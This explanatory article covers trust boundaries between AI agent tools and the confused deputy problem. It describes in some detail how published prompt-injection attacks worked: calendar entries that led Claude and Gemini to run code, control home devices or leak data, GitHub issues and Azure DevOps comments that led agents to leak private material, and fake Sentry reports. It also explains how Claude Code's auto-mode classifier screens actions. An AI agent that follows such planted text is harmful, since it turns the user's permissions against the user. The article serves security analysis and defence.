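# Trust boundaries between tools in AI agents: equal connectors and the confused deputy

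## Agents, connectors and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the result until the task is complete. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "list events" or "run command". Many agents have some tools that read text strangers can write, such as e-mail, web pages or calendar entries, and others that run programs, send messages or move money. Text that arrives through a reading tool can change what the agent does with a powerful one, so a stranger may benefit from the user's permissions.

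Computer security has an older name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a program to use its own authority for a party who lacks it. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust, and so should be checked. Developers and security researchers disagree about whether an agent needs such boundaries between its tools and, if so, where they belong.

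### How an agent reads and acts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as:

aₜ ∼ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the language model, aₜ is the action it produces at step t, and p is the user's prompt. Mₜ is the memory the agent keeps between sessions, and Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory, a list of every earlier action and the observation it returned. The sign ∼ means the model samples the action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs. After the action runs, the agent adds the result to the trajectory and begins the next turn.

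Their example is a cooking assistant that a user asks to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, reads the ingredient list, checks the pantry and places an order. The user wrote p and someone else wrote the recipe, but the formula puts both to the right of the bar, as inputs to the next action, with no separate place for instructions.

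Most users install connectors rather than write tools themselves. A connector is a package that gives the agent a set of tools for one service or for the local machine. Most connectors offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that act on the world.

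The host is the application that runs the agent, loads the connectors and carries out the calls, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host opens a dedicated connection to each MCP server, the program behind a connector, and requests that server's tools. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The host then merges the tools of all servers into one "unified tool registry" that the model can access. When the model produces a call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server, executes it and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation. In the overview's sample code, a single line adds the content of the result to the conversation.

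MCP separates servers from one another. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host controls any interaction between them. A calendar connector therefore cannot call a file-system connector directly, but the same model receives results from both, so a direct call is unnecessary. The standard does not govern how the model uses those results. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, MCP does not dictate how applications use language models or manage the supplied context.

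Any rule at that point has to come from the host. If the host has none, the agent has equal tools, meaning that the output of any tool may influence a call to any other. Two kinds of tool make this arrangement risky. A data source returns results that may contain text by someone other than the user. The other kind can perform a privileged action, which is a tool call that can do serious harm, such as running code, sending data out, deleting or paying. (In security, privilege is the set of actions that a system permits a party to take.) The Model Context Protocol specification warns implementers that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". An agent with a calendar connector and a connector that runs commands has one tool of each kind.

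### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames developers. He says they combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to check whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so.

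That is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes. In direct prompt injection, a legitimate user types the hostile instruction, such as a customer telling a service agent to disregard its rules and explain the company's secret pricing method.

Hosts tell the model where text comes from by labeling each passage with its role, such as user or tool. But the labels are in the same stream of text as the passages, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

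An agent must follow some outside instructions to be useful. For example, a recipe's oven temperature is an instruction from a stranger that the user wants the agent to follow. Siu and colleagues therefore count a case as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction behind an action came from a source the system has not authenticated and the action fails to serve the user's objective. They define an ideal function for judging whether an action serves that objective, and acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it.

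A violation can lie in a single argument of an otherwise proper call. In one of Siu and colleagues' cases, a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. But the source clause of their formal definition excuses an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, so that clause alone would allow the page's choice of card.

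### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy introduced the confused deputy in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short note he calls "a nearly true story". The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
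2. The staff wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the billing file. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output.
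4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler had its license and opened the file.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information and destroyed it.

No component malfunctioned. The code for writing the debugging output was correct at first, and in Hardy's analysis it became wrong only when the staff added the license. From then on the compiler, which in Hardy's phrase "serves two masters", ran with authority from both its user and its license and had no way to keep the two apart.

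An access list, the usual method of file protection, records which parties may do what to a file, but it does not catch the error. In the version of the story in UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides, the operating system checks whether the compiler may write to the billing file, and the compiler has permission. Checking the user's rights would have blocked the write, but the request came from the compiler.

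The slides attribute the problem to "too much ambient authority", meaning authority that a program can use just by naming a thing, without showing who granted it or for what purpose. The compiler was supposed to use its license to write statistics and its user's rights to write debugging output. But both requests reached the operating system in the same form, as a file name from a program with a license.

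Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users have good reasons to want those. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and some users may have legitimate access to the directory. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban with every new file. Tymshare changed the operating system to let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use for each request. This stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and others needed authority over things other than files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for when a program may open a file contained fourteen logical operators.

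His preferred solution is the capability, which in the security sense is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability, for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass it another, for the file that should receive the output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to pass, and typing the file's name would have no effect. Because each capability includes the right to use the file it names, the operating system no longer has to look up the compiler's other rights. The UT Austin slides give the file descriptor, the handle that a program receives for one open file, as an everyday example.

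Hardy also reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists. He was senior architect at Key Logic and had helped build its capability-based operating system, KeyKOS, so he was judging his own work. The logical point about names and rights does not depend on this claim about size.

### Whose permission is missing?

Writers on agents use "confused deputy" for more than one situation, and the differences matter because the repairs differ.

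In one use, the user lacks a permission that the agent has. Siu and colleagues give this a formal condition. Let R be the set of permissions in the system, where a pair (x, y) in R means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target such that:

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R

Suppose an employee asks a company's agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, so it answers. This is close to Hardy's story, because the person giving the order lacks the access needed to carry it out. The remedy is for the agent to act with the permissions of whoever is asking.

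In the other use of the term, the user has permission, but an outsider who wrote something the agent reads does not. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes an agent that has authority from its user and that someone induces to use it for another party, through content the user asked the agent to read. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts this most briefly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In the notation above, (user, target) and (agent, target) are both in R, but (author, target) is not. Siu and colleagues instead classify such cases as indirect prompt injection.

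Limiting the agent to its user's permissions does not stop it from sending private files to a stranger, because the user may both read the files and send e-mail. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes this problem from that of the traditional confused deputy, which is unclear about which party it serves. The agent cannot reliably tell what the party it serves intended, because a request to fetch a page and the instructions inside that page both reach it as text.

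The outsider's text can also travel through several agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) considers a low-privilege agent that retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards the summary to an agent with more privileges.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly. Its deputy is a server that connects many applications to an outside service under one fixed identity. Because the service has a record of the user's earlier consent to this identity, an attacker can register a new application and get access without a new consent screen. The document prescribes separate consent for each application. This flaw would exist even without a language model.

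Trust boundaries between tools are mainly a matter of the outside author, and "confused deputy" without qualification has that meaning in what follows.

### Can such a deputy be repaired?

Surapani and colleagues trace one such failure through a company's systems. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one message contains text that asks for something else, perhaps a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the transfer. The service at the end of the chain can verify who is calling but cannot determine that a stranger's e-mail prompted the call, just as Tymshare's operating system could not determine that a user had chosen the name (SYSX)BILL.

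They list three differences from the operating-system case. First, an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, whereas Hardy's compiler ran fixed code. Second, authority passes through people, operators, runtimes, sub-agents and services, whereas the compiler had two sources of authority within one machine. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document, an e-mail or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call to a programming interface. This last difference may be the most awkward for a defender, because the dangerous input can be any sentence in anything the agent reads. At Tymshare it arrived in one known place, the field for the output file, and an engineer could at least decide what to do with that field.

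David C goes further, concluding from a comparison with SQL injection that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, while a language model is "inherently confusable". In SQL injection, someone types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database executes them. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values a visitor supplies, so the database never interprets a value as a command. This works because databases already treat commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the text so far, so developers have no existing distinction to enforce. Filters, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

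David C argues that this changes the aim of the defence to reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack. Developers should assume that an attack could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He favours safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, including a rule that lowers the model's privileges when it reads a stranger's text. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC later co-wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, is similarly cautious. It advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk.

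David C argues for the "inherently confusable" claim but does not prove it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves it for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof shows that such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, that untrusted text enters the computations that steer the model's behaviour, and that finite training cannot guarantee the right response to every one of the unlimited ways to phrase the same request. The theorem rules out perfect prevention, but it sets no minimum on how often attacks succeed, so a model may still resist nearly all of them. It does not apply to a future design with separate channels for instructions and data.

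*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that this separation would still leave part of the problem unsolved, because hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, an invoice with a false account number contains no command, but an agent that pays it at the user's request will send the money to the wrong account.

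The word "inherently" applies to the model, which is only one part of an agent. Hardy's solution changed what the operating system would accept, without improving the compiler's judgment. But it relied on the compiler's programmers having settled in advance which reference went with which output, so that no input could alter the pairing. A language model lacks this property, so a hostile e-mail can still cause an agent to use a capability it holds to make payments. Designers can make each capability narrow, for example by limiting it to a single payee and amount, but they must also decide what sets those limits before the agent starts to read.

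## How equal tools let a calendar entry run code

In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published a demonstration in which an entry in a user's calendar led Anthropic's Claude to run a stranger's code on the user's computer, a kind of attack called remote code execution. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack that needed only two connectors. One read Google Calendar, and the other, Desktop Commander, could run commands on the local machine. Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that Anthropic distributes through its own marketplace and users install with one click.

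### Words and authority, step by step

The attack began with an ordinary request from the user, which Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* shortens to "check my latest events and take care of it". The outsider needed neither a stolen password nor a bug in either connector.

| Step | Who supplied the words | Who supplied the authority |
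|---|---|---|
| The user installs the connectors and lets the command tool run without asking | The user, through settings | The user, over both the calendar and the computer |
| The user asks Claude to check the latest events and take care of them | The user | The user, who names the calendar but no command tool |
| The calendar connector returns an entry titled "Task Management" | The outsider | The user, for reading the calendar; the outsider has no rights on the computer |
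| Claude picks Desktop Commander and writes a command | Claude, following the outsider's entry | Nobody anew; Claude relies on the permission from the first step |
| The command downloads a code repository and builds it | The outsider, who wrote the code | The user, whose account runs it |

The agent acts with the user's authority throughout, but from the third step on, the outsider's words direct what it does. The outsider never uses the agent, whereas the person at Tymshare who typed the name of the billing file was at least a user of the compiler.

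Getting text into someone's calendar is easy. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explain in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Under the first setting, an outsider needs only the victim's e-mail address. The second still allows invitations from a colleague, a former friend or anyone else the user has dealt with before.

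LayerX puts the critical failure at the fourth step. It argues that a human assistant would have understood "take care of it" as a request to sort out scheduling conflicts, whereas Claude took it as permission to run code. The calendar entry listed, in plain language, the steps for fetching and building the code. LayerX stresses that it used no obfuscation, hidden instructions or adversarial prompt engineering.

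Because the entry is so plain, the case is harder than LayerX's comparison suggests. A developer might well leave such an entry as a reminder and then ask Claude to deal with it, in which case Claude should run the build. The request, the entry and the command could all be identical in an attack, with only the entry's author being different. According to LayerX, Claude Desktop had no hard-coded safeguard against such a workflow, so the model had to decide whether the author mattered.

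LayerX calls the attack reliable but doesn't report the number of trials or the model version. Its demonstration therefore shows that a calendar entry could lead Claude to run code, but not how often this would happen.

The last step let the outsider's code do whatever an ordinary program could do on the user's machine. LayerX describes this as "full system privileges" and lists reading any file, using stored credentials and changing operating system settings. Anthropic told Infosecurity Magazine that the servers' access depends on the user's permissions. These descriptions differ when the user is not an administrator, but even a limited account can usually access the user's own documents and saved passwords.

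### The score, the figures and "zero-click"

LayerX rates the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. Roy Paz, the company's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned the score using CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0. BeyondMachines notes that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier used in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

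In version 3.0 of the scale, a flaw can score 10 only if the attack needs no action by the victim. An otherwise identical flaw that needs one scores 9.6, so the top score depends on the claim that the attack is "zero-click". LayerX writes that the attack requires no user interaction and no confirmation prompt, but the user has to send a request that makes Claude read the calendar. An Anthropic spokesperson said the user must also have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Nassi and colleagues, whose attack on Google's Gemini starts in the same way, call theirs "1/2-click" because it needs a user's request, but people check their calendars several times a day anyway.

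The condition about permissions matters more in practice than the difference between 9.6 and 10, because it determines how many people the attack could reach. LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. It does not say how many of those users had both a connector for outside text and one that runs commands, or how many had switched off the approval prompts. The 10,000 is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of people exposed at the time, because the chain LayerX demonstrated did not cover anyone who lacked one of the two connectors or still approved each command.

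CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute the facts, only who should act on them. Anthropic declined to make a change because it considers the case outside its threat model.

No public evidence shows that anyone used this path against a real victim. The OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, classifies the case as an incident that led directly to harm, but it names no victims and its reasoning refers to "realized harm potential".

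### Three meanings of "equal"

LayerX's complaint about missing trust boundaries combines three properties of the tools, any of which could justify calling them equal:

- **Shared context.** The results of every tool enter the same conversation, and the model writes its next call from that conversation.
- **Shared permissions.** The agent may call any installed tool at any point in a session, using permission the user gave earlier.
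- **No process isolation.** The connector's program runs on the computer without a sandbox, which is an enclosure that limits the files, network connections and other resources a program can reach.

The calendar attack depends on the shared context. If the model that wrote the command had never received the entry's text, in full or in summary, the outsider could not have influenced the command.

The attack also needed shared permissions, but only in the sense that a single agent could use both connectors. They did not need a common credential, since one relied on access to a Google account and the other on an account on the computer. If Desktop Commander had required fresh approval for each command, the attack would have paused until the user decided.

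The attack does not depend on the lack of process isolation, which LayerX emphasises heavily when it contrasts Claude's extensions with Chrome's tightly sandboxed ones. A sandbox is a good defence against a connector whose own code is malicious or faulty, but the calendar connector worked as intended when it returned the text of an event. It would have returned the same text from inside a perfect sandbox, and Claude would have read the same instructions.

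Putting Desktop Commander in a sandbox would achieve more, because the outsider's code could then damage only what the sandbox lets it reach. But the calendar entry would still determine which command runs. To be useful, a command tool also needs access to something, such as a programming project's files, and the outsider's command would have the same access.

Whether the extensions already have a sandbox is disputed. According to *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier*, the extensions come with a promise of sandboxing and permission controls. Paz replies that Anthropic may put them in a container, but that this falls well short of a sandbox. A sandbox would limit what the outsider's code can do once it runs, but it would not affect how a calendar entry came to select that code.

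### Isolated agents in Gemini

Google's Gemini assistant already kept its components separate when Nassi and colleagues attacked it in early 2025, so the attack tested how well isolation works. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each task and hands the pieces to specialised agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context private and returns only its output.

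The researchers put instructions in the title of a meeting invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the Calendar agent fetched the title and returned it, which put the instructions in the orchestrator's context. Nothing happened until the user wrote something like "thanks". The orchestrator then started the Google Home agent, which opened the windows of the user's apartment. In other runs, that agent switched on the boiler or the lights.

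The Calendar agent could not start the Home agent, but its output reached the one component that could. MCP's separation of servers leaves the same gap. Because of the delay, a check that covered only the turn in which Gemini read the calendar would have found nothing wrong.

On Android phones, the researchers' attacks reached beyond Google's own services. An invitation could make Gemini open the Zoom app and stream video of the user into the attacker's meeting. Two invitations together made the phone's browser visit an address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, which the attacker's server recorded. This attack used a calendar reader and a function for opening links, neither of which looks especially dangerous by itself.

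Nassi and colleagues demonstrated most of their fourteen scenarios and rated ten of the fourteen as high risk or worse. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimate that their own proposed defences would bring every scenario down to medium risk or lower, but they based this on rescoring how hard each attack would be and did not rerun the attacks. One of their proposals is to isolate the agents' contexts, which Gemini already did. A more relevant one forbids the orchestrator to launch an agent after a tool has brought in external data, because that is where the injected text crossed from one tool to another.

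In January 2026, after Google's repairs, the security company Miggo described another way to use calendar invitations to extract private data through Gemini, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*.

### From bug reports to private files and running code

Software development has produced several similar cases, because programmers' agents read what strangers write and also have access to valuable systems.

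The best-known case involves GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at Invariant Labs placed instructions in such an issue and then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. The leaked material included the names of private projects, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

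A single connector supplied all the tools in this attack, so a boundary only between connectors would not have stopped it. The boundary that mattered was between repositories. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and sells a product that can enforce it. As in the calendar case, the user's settings played a part. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

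Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the flaw by changing its server alone, because the server's code worked as intended. GitHub (2025) announced a partial fix in August 2025. Its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. This closes a common route for stolen passwords and keys, but it probably would not have stopped Invariant Labs' demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate does not look like a credential.

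Manifold Security found much the same weakness in Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how an attacker with access to one project hid instructions in the description of a pull request there. The instructions were in an HTML comment, which the website does not display but the server passes to the agent. When a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent used the reviewer's permissions to access a pipeline (an automated build or release process) and retrieve confidential wiki pages in a second project. It then posted those pages, which the attacker was not allowed to see, on the attacker's pull request.

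Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content so the model can distinguish it from instructions. Microsoft used it in the tools that returned pipeline and wiki content, but not in the one that returned pull request descriptions. Applying it everywhere would have made the attack harder, though the researchers say it would not have removed the risk. By late July 2026 Microsoft had acknowledged and triaged the report, but Underhill mentions no completed fix.

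The closest parallel to the calendar entry is an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone who copies the key can send a false one. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers wrote false reports that looked like Sentry's own advice on resolving an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent followed the advice and ran the attacker's package with the developer's permissions.

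Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Some agents ran the code despite prompts to ignore untrusted data. The scale of the test is less clear because the accounts differ. Tenet Security reports more than 100 agents in controlled testing, Muncaster reports more than 100 real-world targets, and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes assistants at more than 100 companies. The larger figure of 2,388 is the number of organisations with a usable public key, and not all of them necessarily had an agent that would run the code.

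Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media says a broader fix is difficult because the agents still treat untrusted output as commands. The filter can block reports that resemble the ones Tenet sent, but Sentry must keep accepting reports from strangers' browsers because its purpose is to collect them.

All these accounts come from researchers, and some have a commercial interest in the result. Invariant Labs and Tenet each offer a tool against the attack they describe. There is some sign that others are interested too. Microsoft (2026) found an actor opening issues with hidden instructions on a copy of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot there handled new issues automatically and could search the code, read files and create pull requests. Microsoft believes the actor was testing which instructions worked on the copy before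 disclosing or exploiting them. This is evidence of preparation on a live service, but not of a successful theft.

### Counting the paths

Each case joins a source that outsiders can write to with an action that the user would not have offered them. The number of such pairs grows faster than the number of tools. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has six data sources: e-mail, a calendar, web search, shared documents, a chat service and an error tracker. It also has four privileged actions, which are running a command, sending a message, deleting a file and making a payment. Equal tools allow every pairing:

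6 data sources × 4 privileged actions = 24 possible paths

The user may need only two of the 24 paths. In one, the agent reads the calendar and sends messages to answer invitations. In the other, it reads the error tracker and runs commands to repair faults. The other 22 paths exist because no rule excludes them. A seventh source, such as a recipe connector, adds four more, and a fifth privileged action would add six to the original 24. Someone who installs the recipe connector sees a harmless tool for reading recipes and has no particular reason to think about payments.

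The count measures exposure and is a poor guide to the probability of an attack. The paths also differ greatly in what they allow. A tool that runs any command can usually also delete files and send data, so keeping calendar text away from the delete function achieves little if that text can still reach the command tool.

Leaks also involve a third element, a store of private data, such as the private repositories in the GitHub case. If three of the six sources also hold private material, and two of the four actions can send data out, there are 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 ways to combine an entry point for an outsider's text, a private store and an exit. Some of these use the same service twice, as in one of the Gemini attacks, where an e-mail caused the assistant to leak the subject of another e-mail.

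Which paths are necessary depends on the user. LayerX maintains that there is no legitimate reason for calendar data to pass automatically to a privileged local tool unless the user has given informed consent at least once. A developer who schedules builds in a private calendar might want that path and would gladly consent to it. For most other people, it would be one of the 22 paths they never use.

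Removing the unused paths would have stopped the calendar attack for those people, but not the attack through Sentry. A developer who asks an agent to fix errors wants it to read the error reports and run code in response, so the false report used one of the two paths that the user in the example needs.

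## The case for equal tools: user choice and a careful model

Anthropic declined to change Claude Desktop after LayerX's report because the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model sets out which attackers and failures a product should withstand. In its reply, which Infosecurity Magazine printed, Anthropic described the app's MCP support as a local development tool that runs in the user's own environment, where users choose and configure the servers and grant their permissions. A spokesperson added that people should be as cautious about installing an MCP server as any other third-party software.

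A fuller version of the argument starts with the fact that people own their computers and may run what they like on them. Most programs a user starts can already reach the same files as the user. Users also know which tools their work requires, while a developer who sets fixed rules between tools has to guess. On this view, an agent should be free to combine any tools its user has installed, and protection should come from the user's choice of tools and from a model that can tell sensible actions from harmful ones.

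### What the user agreed to

The comparison with ordinary software works best for the command tool. Desktop Commander exists to run commands, just as a backup program exists to copy and delete files. Someone who installs it and then lets it run commands without asking for approval has made two deliberate choices. A product that overrode those choices would be worse for people who meant them.

But Anthropic presented these connectors as tools for non-technical users as well as cautious developers. When it introduced Desktop Extensions, it said that local MCP servers had remained "largely inaccessible to non-technical users", who would have had to install programming software and edit configuration files by hand. One-click installation would open the servers to everyone. Anthropic also promised a curated directory with "no searching GitHub or vetting code", and a team that would review submissions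 for quality and security. A non-technical user could reasonably have thought that someone else had done the vetting. In the security documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic now describes the review more narrowly. It checks connectors against its listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

Better vetting would not have stopped the calendar attack. Being careful about third-party software mostly means being careful about its vendor, and a buyer can look up who made a program and what access it requests. In LayerX's demonstration, the harmful text came from an outsider whom the user had never chosen and could not have looked up at installation.

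Defenders of the analogy can reply that e-mail programs and word processors also open files from strangers, and that their users have learned to be careful. But those users expect a word processor to display a stranger's document without running commands in it, and most developers would call it a bug if opening the document were enough to run them. The analogy is a good reason to hold users responsible for installing Desktop Commander, but not for the text of every invitation they receive.

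Anthropic's advice elsewhere reflects this difference. The Claude apps have a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which nothing checks the agent's actions. Anthropic tells people to use it only when they completely trust every action, connector, file and app involved in the task. Because the list includes files, people must trust what the tools read as well as the tools themselves, and few people can vouch for everything in a calendar that accepts invitations from outside.

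### When outside text should lead to action

The argument from usefulness is stronger, because much of an agent's value comes from combining tools. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps*, the more apps a user connects, the more Claude can do. Companies keep giving agents tools that act as well as tools that read. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read until July 2026, when it became able to send e-mail, manage calendar events and change files if an administrator enables it. Since June, teams have also been able to give Claude a task by tagging it in a Slack conversation, where the details may be in messages from several colleagues.

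Software development is the clearest legitimate case for letting outside text influence an agent's work. A developer can comment on a pull request and ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a problem found in review or to repair failing automated checks. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that Codex then starts a task with the pull request as context and can push a fix if it has permission. The pull request, the review and the error messages should all influence what Codex changes, even if the developer wrote none of them. A strict rule against outside text influencing code would make this feature impossible.

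Isolation also makes an agent less useful. When Claude runs code on its website, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers that has no access to the user's files. Anthropic notes that this keeps the potential damage very small but limits what Claude can do just as severely. People install local connectors because they want the agent to reach their own machine.

LayerX might accept all of this for bug reports and still insist that calendar data should never pass automatically to a privileged local tool without explicit, informed consent. But users may have reasons to pass calendar data to a local program. For example, a consultant may want a timesheet built from the week's appointments, or a folder of notes for each of tomorrow's meetings.

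These examples do not refute LayerX's claim if the user asks for them, because a request to make a folder for each meeting is itself explicit consent. A vague request, such as "get me ready for tomorrow", is a better counterexample. Making the folders would be a helpful interpretation, and hardly anyone would want a special warning about calendar data first, so LayerX's claim is too broad if read literally.

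The argument is much more convincing for the attack LayerX demonstrated. In the folder example, calendar text supplies the name of a meeting, and the agent chooses a harmless command to use it in. In the attack, the calendar text determined which program ran. Some developers want calendar text to do this, for scheduled builds, but we can expect them to say so explicitly.

Anthropic and LayerX, then, disagree about what counts as consent. Anthropic treats the user's settings as permission for what followed. LayerX requires informed consent, and users can't tell from the setting for allowing commands that the author of a calendar entry may choose which commands run.

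### How auto mode reviews an action

Since March 2026 Anthropic has offered auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions before they run. This safeguard suits the case for equal tools because it lets tools influence one another. It aims to avoid both constant approval prompts and no checks at all. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

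Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which Claude Code handles a proposed tool call:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule normally lets the call through.
2. If no rule settles the matter, it permits read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, with some exceptions for protected files and for reading elsewhere on the computer.
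3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connectors.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Only tool calls it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons about the case before deciding.

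The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for Claude. Claude Code removes tool results and Claude's own prose. This prevents Claude from persuading the classifier to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user agreed to it earlier, and keeps hostile text in a web page or calendar entry from reaching the classifier directly. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives the attempt but not the file. The attempt is suspicious whatever prompted it.

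A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning but still passes the text along. To succeed, an attack must therefore influence the agent despite any warning and then produce an action that the classifier classifies as safe and in line with the user's request.

By default, the classifier treats only the working directory and the online repositories already linked to it as trusted. It has a long list of actions to block, among them:

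- downloading code and running it
- sending sensitive data to outside services
- deleting files that existed before the session, if they cannot be recovered
- changing live production systems
- weakening security, for example by switching off a safety check

Users can override most of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. Anthropic explains in the configuration guide that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A request cannot override the stricter rule against sending data out, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

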